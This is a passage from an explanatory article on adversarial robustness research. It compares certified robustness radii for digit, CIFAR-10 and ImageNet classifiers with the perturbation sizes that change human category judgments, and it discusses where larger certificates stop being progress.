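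In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) used adversarially trained networks to design changes to larger photographs, 224×224 ImageNet images. Online workers saw each image for a fifth of a second and chose one of nine animal classes. When the changes had an l_2 length of 30, about 90% of the answers no longer matched the original class. Some of those images may have been hard to recognise, since the workers had no "cannot tell" option. But when the changes were aimed at a particular class, workers chose that class 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. These targeted changes began to have a clear effect at a length of about 9, while two ImageNet photographs are typically about 130 apart. Changes designed with an ordinary network hardly affected the workers' answers.

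### Where current certificates are too large

The table sets these results beside some of the largest radii that researchers now certify:

| Images and norm | Certified radius | Changes that reach another class | Over-stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, l_infinity | 0.4 for 87% of images | 0.3 for 26% of hand-edited digits, 0.4 for 88% | Demonstrated |
| Digits, l_2 | 2.89 on average | 2.83 for the closest 4 and 9 | Plausible but untested |
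| CIFAR-10, l_2 | 1.75 for 23% of images | At most 1.74 for about 3% of images | Possible for a few images |
| ImageNet, l_2 | 3.0 for 29% of images | 19 and 22 for replaced objects, roughly 9 to 30 for designed changes | Unlikely for most images |

In the CIFAR-10 comparison, changing every value by 8 grey levels produces a change with an l_2 length of 1.74. Only a few images are at risk at that radius. Most have no certificate there, so larger radii would still be an improvement for nearly all images.

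On digits, increasing the l_infinity radius beyond 0.3 is no longer clearly progress. The l_2 results should also be checked. The closest 4 and 9 cannot both have a radius of 2.89 if the model classifies both correctly, and redrawing part of a digit to make it a different one may take a smaller l_2 change than the distance to another digit in the dataset. Tramèr and colleagues' human study did not include images with an l_2 limit.

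On ImageNet, certified radii could grow several times larger before they reached the size of the perturbations that changed people's answers. Small, faint objects are an exception. Suppose a distant bird covers 8×8 pixels and differs from the sky by 51 grey levels in every colour channel. Erasing it takes an l_2 change of only 2.8. A classifier with a certified radius of 3.0 around that photograph must give the same answer whether or not the bird is there.
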